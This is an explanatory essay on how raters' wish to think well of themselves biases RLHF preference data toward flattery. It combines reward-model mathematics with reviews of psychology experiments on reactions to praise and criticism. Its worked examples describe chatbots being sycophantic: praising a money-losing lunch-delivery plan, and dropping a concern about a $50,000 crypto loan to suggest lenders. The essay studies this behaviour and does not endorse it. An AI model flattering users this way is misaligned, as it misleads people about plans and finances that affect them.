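# How raters' wish to think well of themselves biases human preference data toward flattery

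## How ratings train a language model, and why raters may favour praise

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human opinion. Raters, some of them paid annotators and some ordinary users, read two or more answers to the same message and choose the one they think is better. Developers record these choices as preference data and use them to adjust the model to produce more answers of the chosen kind. Often the rater also wrote the message, so the answer is a comment on the rater's own work, opinions or conduct. This gives the rater a reason to prefer praise, whether or not it is true.

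Suppose a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of a plan for a lunch-delivery business. The meals would sell for $9 each, but the costs, which are scattered over several pages, add up to $11 a meal. In one answer, the chatbot calls the idea original, admires the market research and wishes the user luck with the launch. In the other, it points out that the business would lose $2 on every meal and suggests fixing this first. The user then has to click on the better answer, and the praise is more pleasant to read even though the criticism is more useful to anyone who means to open the business.

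### From a click to a trained model

Developers usually train a chatbot on such clicks through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. That version started from a model that had already learned to imitate answers written by people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes similar work at Anthropic, treats only three steps as essential: collecting human comparisons, fitting a model of the preferences in them, and training the chatbot against that model.

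The raters' only part in training is to compare answers. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at a time, and a ranking of four answers yields six pairs. Bai and colleagues showed their workers two answers and let them mark how strongly they preferred one. They dropped the comparisons with the weakest marking and counted all the others equally, so a user's moderate preference for the praise of the lunch plan counts as much as a strong one.

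The developers then fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, which estimates how much raters would like the answer. Something has to connect these numbers to the raters' choices, and the standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use in their analysis of the process:

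P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and the higher-scoring answer wins more often as the gap grows. Suppose 100 users compare the two answers about the lunch plan and 60 choose the praise. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. For this pair, that gives a gap equal to the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41, since sigmoid(0.41) is about 0.60. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5.41 and 5 would fit as well as 0.41 and 0. The calculation doesn't use the users' reasons, so the gap would be the same whether they chose the praise because it was better written or because it cheered them up.

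In the last step, the chatbot generates answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to raise the scores. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits how much training can change the chatbot to raise its score. They used about 31,000 prompts for this step, with no human labels, so the raters' tastes shape many answers that no rater sees. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that preference data can reward agreement with the user, which training can then amplify.

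*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. That leaves little evidence of why raters preferred praise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute the common assumption that the labels reflect a stable preference and that disagreement between raters is noise around it. They argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or construct a preference on the spot from cues in the situation. A wish to think well of oneself would be a different problem. Random error shrinks as the number of raters grows, but if most users favour praise of their own plans, collecting more of their votes measures that bias more precisely without reducing it.

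### Flattery, sycophancy and warranted agreement

In ordinary English, sycophancy implies a motive. The dictionary entries that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects describe insincere or servile praise of powerful people by someone who wants an advantage from them. According to *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), research on human communication also treats flattery as a strategy, but a chatbot's flattery comes from its design and training objectives rather than calculated self-interest. Insincerity is hard to establish in a language model, so flattery here means praise or endorsement of a person that is more favourable than the evidence warrants. One can judge this by comparing the praise with the thing praised.

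How much praise the evidence warrants can depend on who is asking. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) treats praise of the person, the effort and the result separately, and defines the excess of each as max(0, P − W), where P is the amount of praise in the answer and W is the amount warranted. W rises with how far the quality of the contribution exceeds what one would expect from that person. Praise for adding 5 and 5 suits a small child but would be excessive for a mathematics professor. This definition works well for encouragement, and "good work for a first attempt" may be a fair thing to tell a student who wrote the lunch plan. It works less well for forecasts, because whether a business that spends $11 to earn $9 will make money does not depend on who wrote the plan.

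Sycophancy is a wider term than flattery and covers a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it along these lines, and includes both omission and praise of a user's plans without enough criticism. In one of its worked examples, a user wants to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency, brushes off the model's concern and asks for help finding good rates. The model then stops raising the concern and suggests lenders. Even if everything it said about the lenders were accurate, the answer would be sycophantic because it leaves out the concern.

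Definitions of sycophancy differ on whether the user has to be wrong about a fact. The formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues counts only agreement with a false belief, which makes the mathematics tractable. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) drops that condition and counts any case in which the model puts affirming the user ahead of independent judgment. The lunch plan example requires the broader definition. "This will be profitable" is false on the plan's own figures, but "what an exciting idea" is neither true nor false, and an answer containing only such remarks would leave the user no better informed.

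Vennemeyer and colleagues also stress that praise and agreement can occur separately. A model can reject a user's conclusion while lavishly praising the reasoning, or confirm a correct sum without any praise. Some agreement is warranted, such as confirming a user's true remark that the offices nearby have few places to eat, or acknowledging the work that went into the plan. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates genuine from sycophantic agreement by checking the user's claim against the correct answer. It considers only cases where the model gives that answer under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance is not counted as sycophancy. Raters' choices need the same care. A rater who picks the more agreeable answer may be picking the more accurate one, and nobody can tell from the choice without knowing whether the plan was any good.

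### What the user may want from the answer

Self-enhancement is the motive to see oneself, and be seen, favourably. If this motive guides the user's choice, they will choose the praise even if they privately had doubts about the plan. The motive is probably stronger in someone who thinks of themselves as an entrepreneur than in someone who wrote the plan for homework.

Self-verification is the motive to have one's existing view of oneself confirmed, even when that view is negative. Ashokkumar and Swann explain in *The Saboteur Within* that a stable view of oneself makes the world more predictable and tells a person how to behave toward others, so praise that contradicts it is unsettling. If this motive guides the choice, a user who believes they are good at business should choose the praise, while one who believes they are hopeless with money should choose the criticism, because it seems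 to come from something that understands them.

Both motives should lead a confident user to choose the same answer, so only the choices of users with a low opinion of their own abilities can distinguish the two motives. Preference data do not normally record what users think of themselves. The answers are also about a plan, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues distinguish judgments of a user's work from judgments of the user. A person can think poorly of one spreadsheet while thinking well of themselves. Self-verification should therefore influence the choice only to the extent that the user sees the plan as evidence of what they are like.

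Feedback rejection means discounting unwelcome feedback by finding fault with the test, the evidence or the person who gave it. A user who does this responds to criticism of the lunch plan by deciding that the chatbot has misunderstood the catering trade, or that the cost figures were only rough. They too choose the praise, but they sincerely think it is the better-reasoned answer. Rejection is more a way of acting on a wish than a separate wish, and it could also serve self-verification, since a user with a low opinion of their abilities might dismiss the praise as generic. Rejection also makes the problem harder to fix with instructions, because a rater told to reward accuracy can honestly believe they are doing so.

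The user may have voted for the praise without any of these motives, simply because they missed the flaw. The costs were spread over several pages, and the user had presumably missed it when writing the plan. Shapira and colleagues use the term self-agreement for the general tendency of raters to favour the answer that matches what they already believe. Self-agreement and self-enhancement produce the same data from the same person, but they call for different remedies. Showing the arithmetic more clearly should help a user who overlooked the flaw, but it might do very little for one who does not want to know about it.

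### Who is doing the rating

All of these predictions concern a user judging an answer about their own plan. Many raters are in some other position.

Users who rate their own chats have the most at stake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the votes on Chatbot Arena, an open platform where people compare answers from different models, come from real users. A visitor who submits the lunch plan there may be about to put their savings into it.

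Some paid annotators also judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat with a model about any topic or task and to choose between two answers at every turn. They told the workers that "lying isn't helpful", left the meaning of helpfulness largely to their intuition, and did not expect them to check many facts. A worker could discuss a real plan or make one up in a minute, and would be unlikely to feel very proud of an invented one. Shapira and colleagues call labelling author-coupled when the person who supplies the prompt also judges the answers, which describes both these workers and Arena visitors. They conjecture that author-coupled labels produce more sycophantic models than independent labels do, reasoning that an author is likely to share the mistake in the prompt. Self-enhancement would give a second reason to expect this.

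Some annotators judge a stranger's prompt while imagining that they wrote it. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to do something like this in borderline cases, by asking themselves which output they would rather receive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the workers in Anthropic's dataset as choosing "as if they had written the requests", although the people who collected the dataset say the workers did write them. The two situations can be hard to separate, because someone paid to write a request is perhaps partly pretending to want the answer.

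In a third-party rating, an outsider judges an exchange between a chatbot and someone else. The guidelines in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf and colleagues, 2023) suit this role because reviewers are supposed to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, research whether a reply is accurate, and avoid judging by personal beliefs. An outsider who reads the lunch plan has no pride invested in it and can add up the costs impartially.

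The rater's role matters because self-enhancement can affect a comparison only if the responses concern the rater. The pull toward praise should therefore be strongest for the user with a real plan, weaker for the annotator with an invented one, weaker again for the annotator who only imagines being the author, and absent for the outsider. This ordering is a prediction. Most of the psychology behind it comes from people receiving feedback about themselves in settings without a chatbot, and those findings may not carry over unchanged to paid annotation.

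Outside raters can misread what the user wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge of their contractors, who worked mostly on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They may also favour the kinder answer out of sympathy with a stranger. And they have an employer to please. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats InstructGPT's contractors as an extension of the researchers who hired them, partly because OpenAI used agreement with its researchers' judgments to select them. Raters who want to look competent would then tend to favour whatever the researchers seem to value, which could be frank criticism or warmth.

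In real projects, the same person may rate answers both to their own messages and to prompts they didn't write. For the Community Alignment dataset, presented in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare answers to prompts fixed in advance and to prompts of their own. Annotators wrote every user message after the first turn, so someone who started with a fixed prompt would be rating answers to their own messages from the second turn on.

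Anyone who trains a model on such ratings needs to know when raters reward flattery, which may depend on what they believe about themselves, what they have at stake and whose work they are judging. They also need to know which ways of asking bring out a preference for accurate feedback. Candidates include asking a third party, asking the same person later, and giving the rater something to lose by being wrong. A method that only made raters harsher would not solve the problem, because some business plans are good and the users who wrote them should be told so.

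## What people enjoy hearing and what they believe about themselves

Praise can please people who do not believe it. The user with the lunch-delivery plan may enjoy hearing the chatbot call the idea original, yet suspect that it says this about every idea. Whether the user votes for the praise then depends on whether the vote reflects the enjoyment or the suspicion. Psychologists have measured these two reactions separately since the 1980s, mostly in students who thought another person had just assessed them.

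### Feedback on a speech

Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987) ran the basic experiment, reported in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*. They gave a large group of psychology students a questionnaire about social confidence, with scores from 16 to 80, and recruited people from the top fifth (above 66) and the bottom fifth (below 51). Of the 106 students who took part, they dropped five who had become suspicious of the procedure.

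Each student read aloud some passages from Desmond Morris's *The Naked Ape* while another participant supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. Five minutes later the experimenter brought in this evaluator's handwritten impression, which the researchers had in fact written beforehand. One version described the student as socially self-confident and probably at ease with strangers. The other said the opposite on each point. The students then rated the accuracy of the note and the evaluator's ability to judge people, filled in a checklist of their current mood, and answered three questions about how much they liked the evaluator, two of which the researchers kept for the analysis. These were the average scores, where a higher mood score means a better mood:

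| Measure (possible range) | Positive self-view, favourable note | Positive self-view, unfavourable note | Negative self-view, favourable note | Negative self-view, unfavourable note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the note (5–45) | 32.5 | 10.5 | 20.6 | 29.2 |
| Evaluator's ability to judge people (4–36) | 26.3 | 12.1 | 18.2 | 22.5 |
| Mood (0–89) | 67.1 | 55.1 | 59.9 | 52.0 |
| Liking for the evaluator (2–18) | 12.9 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 10.1 |

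Students with a negative view of themselves rated the unfavourable note almost nine points more accurate than the favourable one and thought its author more insightful. But those who received the unfavourable note reported a worse mood than those who received the favourable one. So judgments of accuracy mostly followed self-verification, while mood followed self-enhancement. The favourable note's effect on mood did not differ reliably between students with a negative view of themselves and the other students.

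Liking for the evaluator fell between mood and judgments of accuracy. Both groups preferred the evaluator who wrote the favourable note, the confident students by 5.9 points and the others by 2.9. The researchers found that liking was the only measure that varied with both mood and accuracy judgments. A vote for the better of two chatbot answers may well be a similar mixture, since raters are asked to report neither their mood nor how accurate each answer is.

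"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the students' opinions of themselves, not truth. The note had nothing to do with the speech, so the students could compare it only with those opinions. The opinions had some basis, because observers who watched the speeches rated the confident group as more sociable (95.9 against 85.1). But someone with an inflated opinion of themselves would presumably find inflated praise accurate too.

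The students with negative self-views were only mildly negative. They averaged 46 on the confidence questionnaire, two points below the midpoint, while the confident group averaged 70. Swann and colleagues suggest that favourable notes got somewhat higher accuracy scores overall because praise matched the confident group's self-view better than criticism matched the other group's.

The order of the questions also mattered. Among the students who answered the mood and liking questions first, about half the total, mood differed by 14.7 points depending on which note they had received, and liking for the evaluator differed by 5.6 points. Among those who answered the accuracy questions first, the differences were only 5.0 and 2.2 points. Thinking about accuracy may have weakened the students' feelings, or the feelings may have faded during the few minutes it took to answer. The study's design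 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Later work has mostly found the same division. Jussim, Yen and Aiello (1995), in *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback*, gave 172 people positive or negative feedback on an anagram test. Everyone felt better after positive feedback, but people with low self-esteem considered the negative feedback more accurate and took more responsibility for it. *Self-discrepancy and elaboration of self-conceptions as factors influencing reactions to feedback* used fictitious personality test results with 114 participants and again found that people felt better after positive feedback.

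An earlier field study by Moreland and Sweeney got a different result. They asked students about their midterm exam results, and those with low self-esteem generally thought that good results described them better than bad ones. Swann and colleagues reply that most students have fairly high self-esteem, so a split at the median puts many confident people in the "low" group. That is plausible, but it also means that researchers should expect to find self-verification of negative views only in a minority of people, whom they may have to recruit specially.

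### Why a liking for praise does not reveal the motive

Roughly 70% of people in an unselected sample view themselves positively, according to *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010). When these people welcome praise, they may want to enhance their view of themselves or to confirm it. Dozens of studies that psychologists cite as evidence of self-enhancement never measured what the participants thought of themselves, and Kwang and Swann argue that psychologists cannot use these studies to tell the two motives apart.

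A little algebra shows what is missing. Let F be +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and let S be +1 for a person with a positive self-view and −1 for a person with a negative one. Then one can write a person's judgment of the feedback as

judgment = a + bF + cS + dFS

Here b is self-enhancement, the pull of praise on everybody, and d is self-verification, the pull of feedback that fits the self-view. The constant a sets the general level, and c allows one group to be more generous than the other. Praise beats criticism by 2(b + d) among people with positive self-views and by 2(b − d) among people with negative ones. A study of confident people alone can estimate b + d but cannot separate the two motives. In a mixed sample with 70% positive self-views, the average gap is 2b + 0.8d, so the group would favour praise even if b were zero.

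The 1987 experiment included people with positive and negative self-views, so we can estimate both the effect of the praise being pleasant (b) and the effect of it fitting the person's self-view (d). For accuracy, the gaps of 22.0 and −8.6 points give b = 3.3 and d = 7.6, so fit had the larger effect. For liking, the gaps of 5.9 and 2.9 give b = 2.2 and d = 0.8, so pleasantness mattered more.

The motive makes no difference to a reward model, but it matters to anyone trying to change the gap. Asking raters a new question might weaken self-enhancement but leave self-verification intact, and either motive is enough to make confident raters favour the praise.

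### Strengths and weaknesses in the same person

Most people are confident about some things and not others. In *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989) first asked 486 students to rate themselves on intellect, sport, looks, art and music, and social skill. Among those with very low self-esteem, 80% named at least one strength, and among those with very high self-esteem, 65% named at least one weakness.

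In the first of three experiments, women answered questions for a computer program that supposedly analysed their personality, then chose which parts of its analysis to read. For each of five attributes, they picked two questions out of six, three about good points ("What is this person's greatest asset at sports and games?") and three about bad ones. Twenty of the women had a clear strength and a clear weakness. On their best attribute they chose an average of 1.30 favourable questions and 0.70 unfavourable ones, compared with 0.75 and 1.25 on their worst. When they ranked the attributes by how much they wanted feedback, half put their best first and only 5% put their worst first. They preferred to hear about their strengths, but wanted mostly criticism when the subject was a weakness.

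A second experiment found the same pattern in 48 pairs of college roommates, who expected the feedback to come from each other. In the third, 26 students chose between evaluators who had supposedly just met them. Of these students, 22 preferred someone who praised their best attribute to someone who criticised their worst. When both evaluators had commented on the worst attribute, 16 preferred the critic to the flatterer.

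The evidence that people want criticism is weaker than the rest. The preference for unfavourable questions about a weakness had a p-value of 0.056, and the preference for the critic had one of 0.069, both just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In the full sample of the first experiment, where 29% of the women did not really consider their "worst" attribute bad, they chose favourable and unfavourable questions about it equally often. Some of the women may also have asked about a weakness in order to improve it. Swann and colleagues doubt this because people are more eager to confirm the self-views they are surest of, whereas someone hoping to learn should ask about the ones they are unsure of.

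General self-esteem hardly affected what people asked to read about a given attribute. How good the user with the lunch plan thinks they are with figures should therefore predict their reaction to a budget correction better than their overall self-esteem does. A confident founder who knows they are bad at arithmetic might welcome the correction but resent being told that the idea is dull.

### Choosing in a hurry

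A person only has to notice that a comment is positive to enjoy it, but to decide whether it fits, they must also recall what they think of themselves and compare the two. In *The Fleeting Gleam of Praise* (1990), Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert tested whether people skip this comparison when they lack the mental resources for it.

In research that Ashokkumar and Swann describe, participants chose whether to interact with a favourable or an unfavourable evaluator. The researchers made some people choose quickly and had others rehearse a phone number while choosing. People with negative self-views picked the favourable evaluator when they were rushed or distracted, but the unfavourable one when they could think undisturbed. In a later study, participants talked into a tape recorder as they decided, and those with negative self-views were often attracted to the praise before they became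 wary of it. One said that it "sounds good" but that the critic "seems to know more about me".

Annotators who rush through many comparisons may be in much the same position as the people rehearsing phone numbers. If so, haste would push raters with a low opinion of their own work toward flattery. It should matter less for confident raters, who would choose the praise with or without the second step. A delay would not necessarily make ratings better, since reflection in these experiments brought back people's view of themselves, which may be wrong.

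### Pooling the studies

Kwang and Swann combined the studies that had measured both self-views and reactions to feedback. They expressed two effects as correlations (r), where 0 means no effect. The self-enhancement effect, which corresponds to b in the equation above, is the general advantage of favourable feedback. The self-verification effect, which corresponds to d, is how much that advantage depends on the self-view.

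| Reaction | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All judgments about the feedback, such as its accuracy and causes | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy judgments alone | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All reported feelings | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Attraction to the evaluator alone | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Seeking out feedback or evaluators | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Quality of a relationship, high risk of rejection | 0.31 | 0.08 |
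| Quality of a relationship, low risk of rejection | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Kwang and Swann conclude that self-enhancement shapes feelings and self-verification shapes judgments. The first and third rows fit this, but the rows closest to a rater's task fit it less well. Accuracy judgments show about as much self-enhancement as reported feelings do. Both motives affect accuracy judgments and attraction to the evaluator almost equally, although attraction mostly reflected self-enhancement in the 1987 experiment.

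The significance tests also make the contrasts look more certain than they are. The reported t statistic for judgments about the feedback is −17.42. A t statistic is a difference divided by its standard error. The average difference between the two effects (−0.067) gives roughly this value if the standard error is the spread between studies (0.27) divided by the square root of the number of participants. It is more sensible to use the number of studies, because the question is whether the difference would hold up in other studies. A rough recalculation then gives a t of about −1.5 for judgments and −0.5 for seeking feedback, neither significant, and about 3 for feelings. The finding that reported feelings mainly follow self-enhancement therefore looks solid. Self-verification is clearly present in judgments and feedback seeking, but the finding that it outweighs self-enhancement there does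 not look solid.

The averages depend on which studies are included. Kwang and Swann excluded several whose designs they thought unfair to one theory or the other, and this raised the self-verification effect on accuracy from 0.20 to 0.33. In the largest excluded study, Anseel and Lievens asked 389 people how useful the feedback was for improving themselves. They found a self-enhancement effect of 0.16 and a self-verification effect of −0.08. Excluding this study is reasonable in a review about perceived accuracy, but developers who ask raters which answer is more helpful are asking something closer to usefulness. People may rate praise as slightly more useful, whatever they think of themselves.

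The last two rows of the table concern rejection. Kwang and Swann reasoned that people who are dating may take criticism as a sign that the relationship is about to end, while a secure spouse can hear that they are disorganised without that fear. They counted studies of dating as high-risk, along with studies of marriage that asked about general worth or qualities such as warmth. Relationships went better with a flattering partner when the risk of rejection was high, and with a partner who shared the person's self-view when it was low. The low-risk average comes from only five studies, and two studies of divorce appear in both groups, once for general traits and once for specific ones. An experiment by Rudich and Vallacher, which Kwang and Swann left out of the averages, is consistent with this pattern. In it, people with negative self-views stopped choosing the critical evaluator when that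 evaluator seemed likely to reject them.

### Blood pressure, collages and questionnaires

Nearly all the evidence about feelings comes from self-reports. Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues (2013), in *Consistency Over Flattery*, suspected that this exaggerates self-enhancement, because people may report the feelings they think they ought to have after success or failure. They put 151 students at Berkeley and Harvard through a simulated job interview. Two trained interviewers either smiled, nodded and praised the student's speech, or frowned, shook their heads and criticised it. They then asked questions.

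In the questionnaires, people reported a worse mood after criticism, whatever their self-esteem. Among criticized students, however, blood pressure during the questions rose more in those with higher self-esteem. The rise was slightly smaller after praise than after criticism in students with high self-esteem, and slightly larger in students with low self-esteem. At Berkeley, coders who watched the recordings without sound saw more unhappiness after criticism than after praise in students with high self-esteem, but no clear difference in the others. At Harvard, the students made collages afterwards, and six professional artists judged those with low self-esteem more creative after criticism than after praise.

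These results are only suggestive. The blood-pressure pattern was significant with both universities combined (p = 0.017) but not at either one alone, and it was not significant during the speech. Ayduk and colleagues also acknowledge that thoughts as well as feelings affect blood pressure, so a student with low self-esteem might have been disagreeing with the praise rather than disliking it. If so, feeling and judgment are less separate than they appear in the questionnaires. This matters more for psychology than for preference data, because reward models learn from raters' votes, which are also conscious reports.

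*Robust preferences for information that violates one's self-perception*, a 2025 preprint about feedback from non-human sources, reports a result that is harder for either motive to explain. In its first two studies, Israeli students rated themselves on traits such as shyness and about a week later filled in short questionnaires on the same traits. Each questionnaire gave a score that the researchers had set either close to the student's own rating or about 30 points away from it on a 100-point scale. The students could give up part of a bonus to raise or lower their chance of retaking a particular questionnaire.

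The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would value scores that agreed with them. Instead, the students paid to retake questionnaires that had contradicted them, especially the unflattering ones, and to avoid those that had agreed. They might have wanted to correct the bad scores, so a third study offered 50 students a choice between seeing their own rating again and seeing a score from an algorithm. When both options paid the same, they chose the algorithm on 620 of 695 trials, though the comparison somewhat favored the algorithm because their own rating could not tell them anything new.

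People can want to see more of a source without believing it. In the second study, students rated the accuracy of scores that matched their self-view at about 93 out of 100. On positive traits, they rated scores about 30 points above their self-view at 48, and scores about 30 points below it at 36. They found both kinds of mismatch hard to believe, though the flattering kind somewhat less so. The drop may be larger than in ordinary conversation, because the students saw a reminder of their own rating just before each score. Still, a user might be curious to read a chatbot's criticism and then vote against it as inaccurate.

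### Predictions for raters

None of these people rated a chatbot's answers, so any conclusion about raters is an inference. The simplest prediction is that raters should favour flattery more when asked which answer they like than when asked which is accurate. This should hold for a user who already doubts the lunch plan, because such a user would enjoy the praise but find the criticism more believable, as the less confident students did in 1987.

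The prediction may fail for a user who is sure of the plan. In the 1987 experiment, confident students rated the praise above the criticism by 55% of the width of the accuracy scale, but by only 37% of the width of the liking scale. Students with negative self-views favoured the criticism by 22% on accuracy and the praise by 18% on liking. If 70% of raters resembled the confident students and 30% resembled those with negative self-views, praise would win by about 32% on accuracy and 31% on liking. This calculation is crude because the scales are not strictly comparable and the experiment left out people whose self-views fell in between. But it suggests that asking about accuracy would change which raters favour flattery without necessarily reducing the total. Only experiments with AI answers can settle how much the wording of the question matters.

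Raters will probably find praise less believable when it goes far beyond how they see themselves, especially if they are asked to judge accuracy. A user who thinks their business plan is decent will probably believe "this is a strong plan" but not "this is the best business plan I have ever seen". Raters would then penalize extravagant flattery but not moderate flattery, which is also harder for anyone else to notice.

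The risk of rejection should be low with a chatbot because it cannot end a friendship over a user's faults. Going by the studies of couples, users with low opinions of themselves should therefore be more willing to accept criticism from a chatbot than from a new acquaintance. This effect should be weaker for users who treat the chatbot as a companion and might take criticism as coldness.

A developer could test some of this by asking users to rate their budgeting skills before showing them the two answers. With enough users at both ends of the scale, the developer could use the votes to estimate b and d separately for chatbot feedback. The question might alter the result, though, because people need to have their self-view in mind before they can compare praise with it, and asking about it would bring it to mind.

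## How people judge tests and critics that give them bad news

In feedback rejection, users judge a correction to be poor because they dislike it. Psychologists have studied such judgments by giving people good or bad news about themselves and then asking what they think of the test, research or person it came from.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, describes a 1985 experiment that resembles a rater's task. Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Holt told people that they had done well or badly on a test of social sensitivity. Everyone then read the same two studies, one concluding that the test was valid and the other that it was not. Compared with people told they had done badly, those told they had done well found the supportive study more convincing and better conducted, and thought less of the critical one. People given bad results had a reason to hope that the test was worthless,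 even though neither study praised or criticised them directly.

### Reasonable doubts about a bad result

Kunda points out that people who fail a test might doubt it even if they have no wish to protect themselves. Someone with good reason to think they are socially sensitive also has good reason to suspect a test that shows otherwise.

A small calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that they are socially sensitive and a 50% chance that the test works. A working test gives the right result 90% of the time, and a useless one passes people at random. Then

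P(fail, if the test works) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

P(fail, if the test is useless) = 0.5

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, puts the chance that the test works at 34% after a fail (0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5)) and 60% after a pass (0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5)). The person should therefore trust the test much more after passing it than after failing it, even if they don't care about the result. A user who has already run two profitable restaurants might doubt a chatbot's negative assessment of the third for the same reason.

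Kunda tried to rule out this explanation in a 1987 study in which people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Men showed no difference, although they presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine. Kunda did not assign people to drink coffee, so the heavy and light drinkers may have differed in other ways. But any such difference would have to matter only to women, and only when the risk was serious, so a wish to be healthy seems a simpler explanation.

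Raters probably resist criticism both because it surprises them and because it hurts. Better evidence should persuade a user who finds a chatbot's criticism merely surprising, but may only give the user more to argue with if the criticism is painful.

### From a threat to a low rating

Psychologists commonly explain the low rating by saying that people examine bad news more closely than good news because it threatens something they want to believe. Most tests and arguments have a fault, so people find one and mark the evidence down for it. In the lunch example, the user reads the praise once and enjoys it, but goes through the criticism line by line and notices that the chatbot has overestimated the cost of the packaging. They then vote for the praise because the criticism "contains errors".

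In 1992, Ditto and Lopez used a fake medical test to study whether people examine bad news more closely. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the experiment. Participants put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some believed that green meant they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. Those hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result than those hoping for no change.

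In another experiment, Ditto and Lopez asked people to judge a student's intelligence from a series of cards, most of them damning, and to stop when they had reached a firm conclusion. People who liked the student turned over more cards than people who disliked the student. Expectations could explain some of these results, because healthy people expect to pass a medical test. Kunda raises the same objection to two related studies in which people who thought they had an enzyme deficiency rated the test as less accurate and the deficiency as less serious. According to Edwards and Smith (1996), psychologists widely accept that prior beliefs affect how closely people examine information. A user may therefore scrutinise criticism of a plan simply because they already believe the plan is sound.

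Some evidence also suggests that people argue with bad news as they read it. In a 1983 study by Wyer and Frey that Kunda discusses, people took an intelligence test, heard that they had done well or badly, and then read a report with arguments for and against such tests. Those who heard they had done badly thought the tests less valid, yet remembered more of the arguments for the tests. Kunda takes this as indirect evidence that they had been trying to refute those arguments.

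This extra effort can improve people's reasoning. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) used a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". People tend to look for cards that fit the rule, but they need to look for cards that could break it. When the rule implied that the participants would die early, or that a threatening stereotype was true, they did far better than people given a harmless or agreeable rule. The lunch-plan user may likewise be right about the packaging. Their vote is biased because they never checked the praise, which could have contained a much bigger mistake.

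People also seem to need grounds for doubting bad news before they can reject it. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies of whether it deters crime. After reading a single study, before seeing any criticisms, people on both sides moved toward its conclusion. Once the researchers had given them criticisms to consider, participants criticised the methods of the study they disagreed with, on grounds such as a small sample or missing controls. Kunda concludes that people will believe unwelcome evidence if they cannot refute it.

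If raters behave this way, they should find a short, specific correction harder to dismiss than a long one. "Your costs come to $11 a meal and you charge $9" leaves the user little to dispute. A page of comments on branding, competitors and consumer trends gives the user more chances to find a weak point, even if most of the comments are sound. A developer could test this by showing raters short and long versions of the same correction.

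### Why telling raters to be honest may not help

Kunda adopts the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for the way people build a case that they think would persuade a neutral observer, without noticing that they have consulted only some of what they know. A rater who does this can be sincere, so an instruction to be honest may have no effect.

Kunda also cites several studies in which people stayed biased even when researchers urged or paid them to be accurate. She thinks accuracy goals help only if people have a better way of reasoning, know that it is better and can bring it to mind. Many of the surviving biases were errors about probability or memory, which have little to do with pride, so they are weak evidence about flattery. Kunda suspected that a desire for accuracy might even strengthen self-serving conclusions, because people who think harder can come up with better excuses. When she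 wrote, no one had seriously tested that idea.

### Finding fault with the critic

People can also dismiss criticism by deciding that the critic is incompetent. In the speech experiment, confident students had a low opinion of evaluators who criticised them, but they knew almost nothing about these evaluators. Sinclair's *Justifying desired impressions of evaluators, motivated activation, application, and inhibition of stereotypes* examined what happens when people have a prejudice they could use against the critic.

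Participants received praise or criticism from a manager who was either Black or White. Those who were criticized considered the Black manager less competent than the White one, but those who were praised did not. Detached observers, who had nothing to gain from thinking badly of the manager, showed no such pattern, so it is unlikely that the criticism simply sounded less competent coming from the Black manager. Participants apparently used the racial stereotype only when it helped them.

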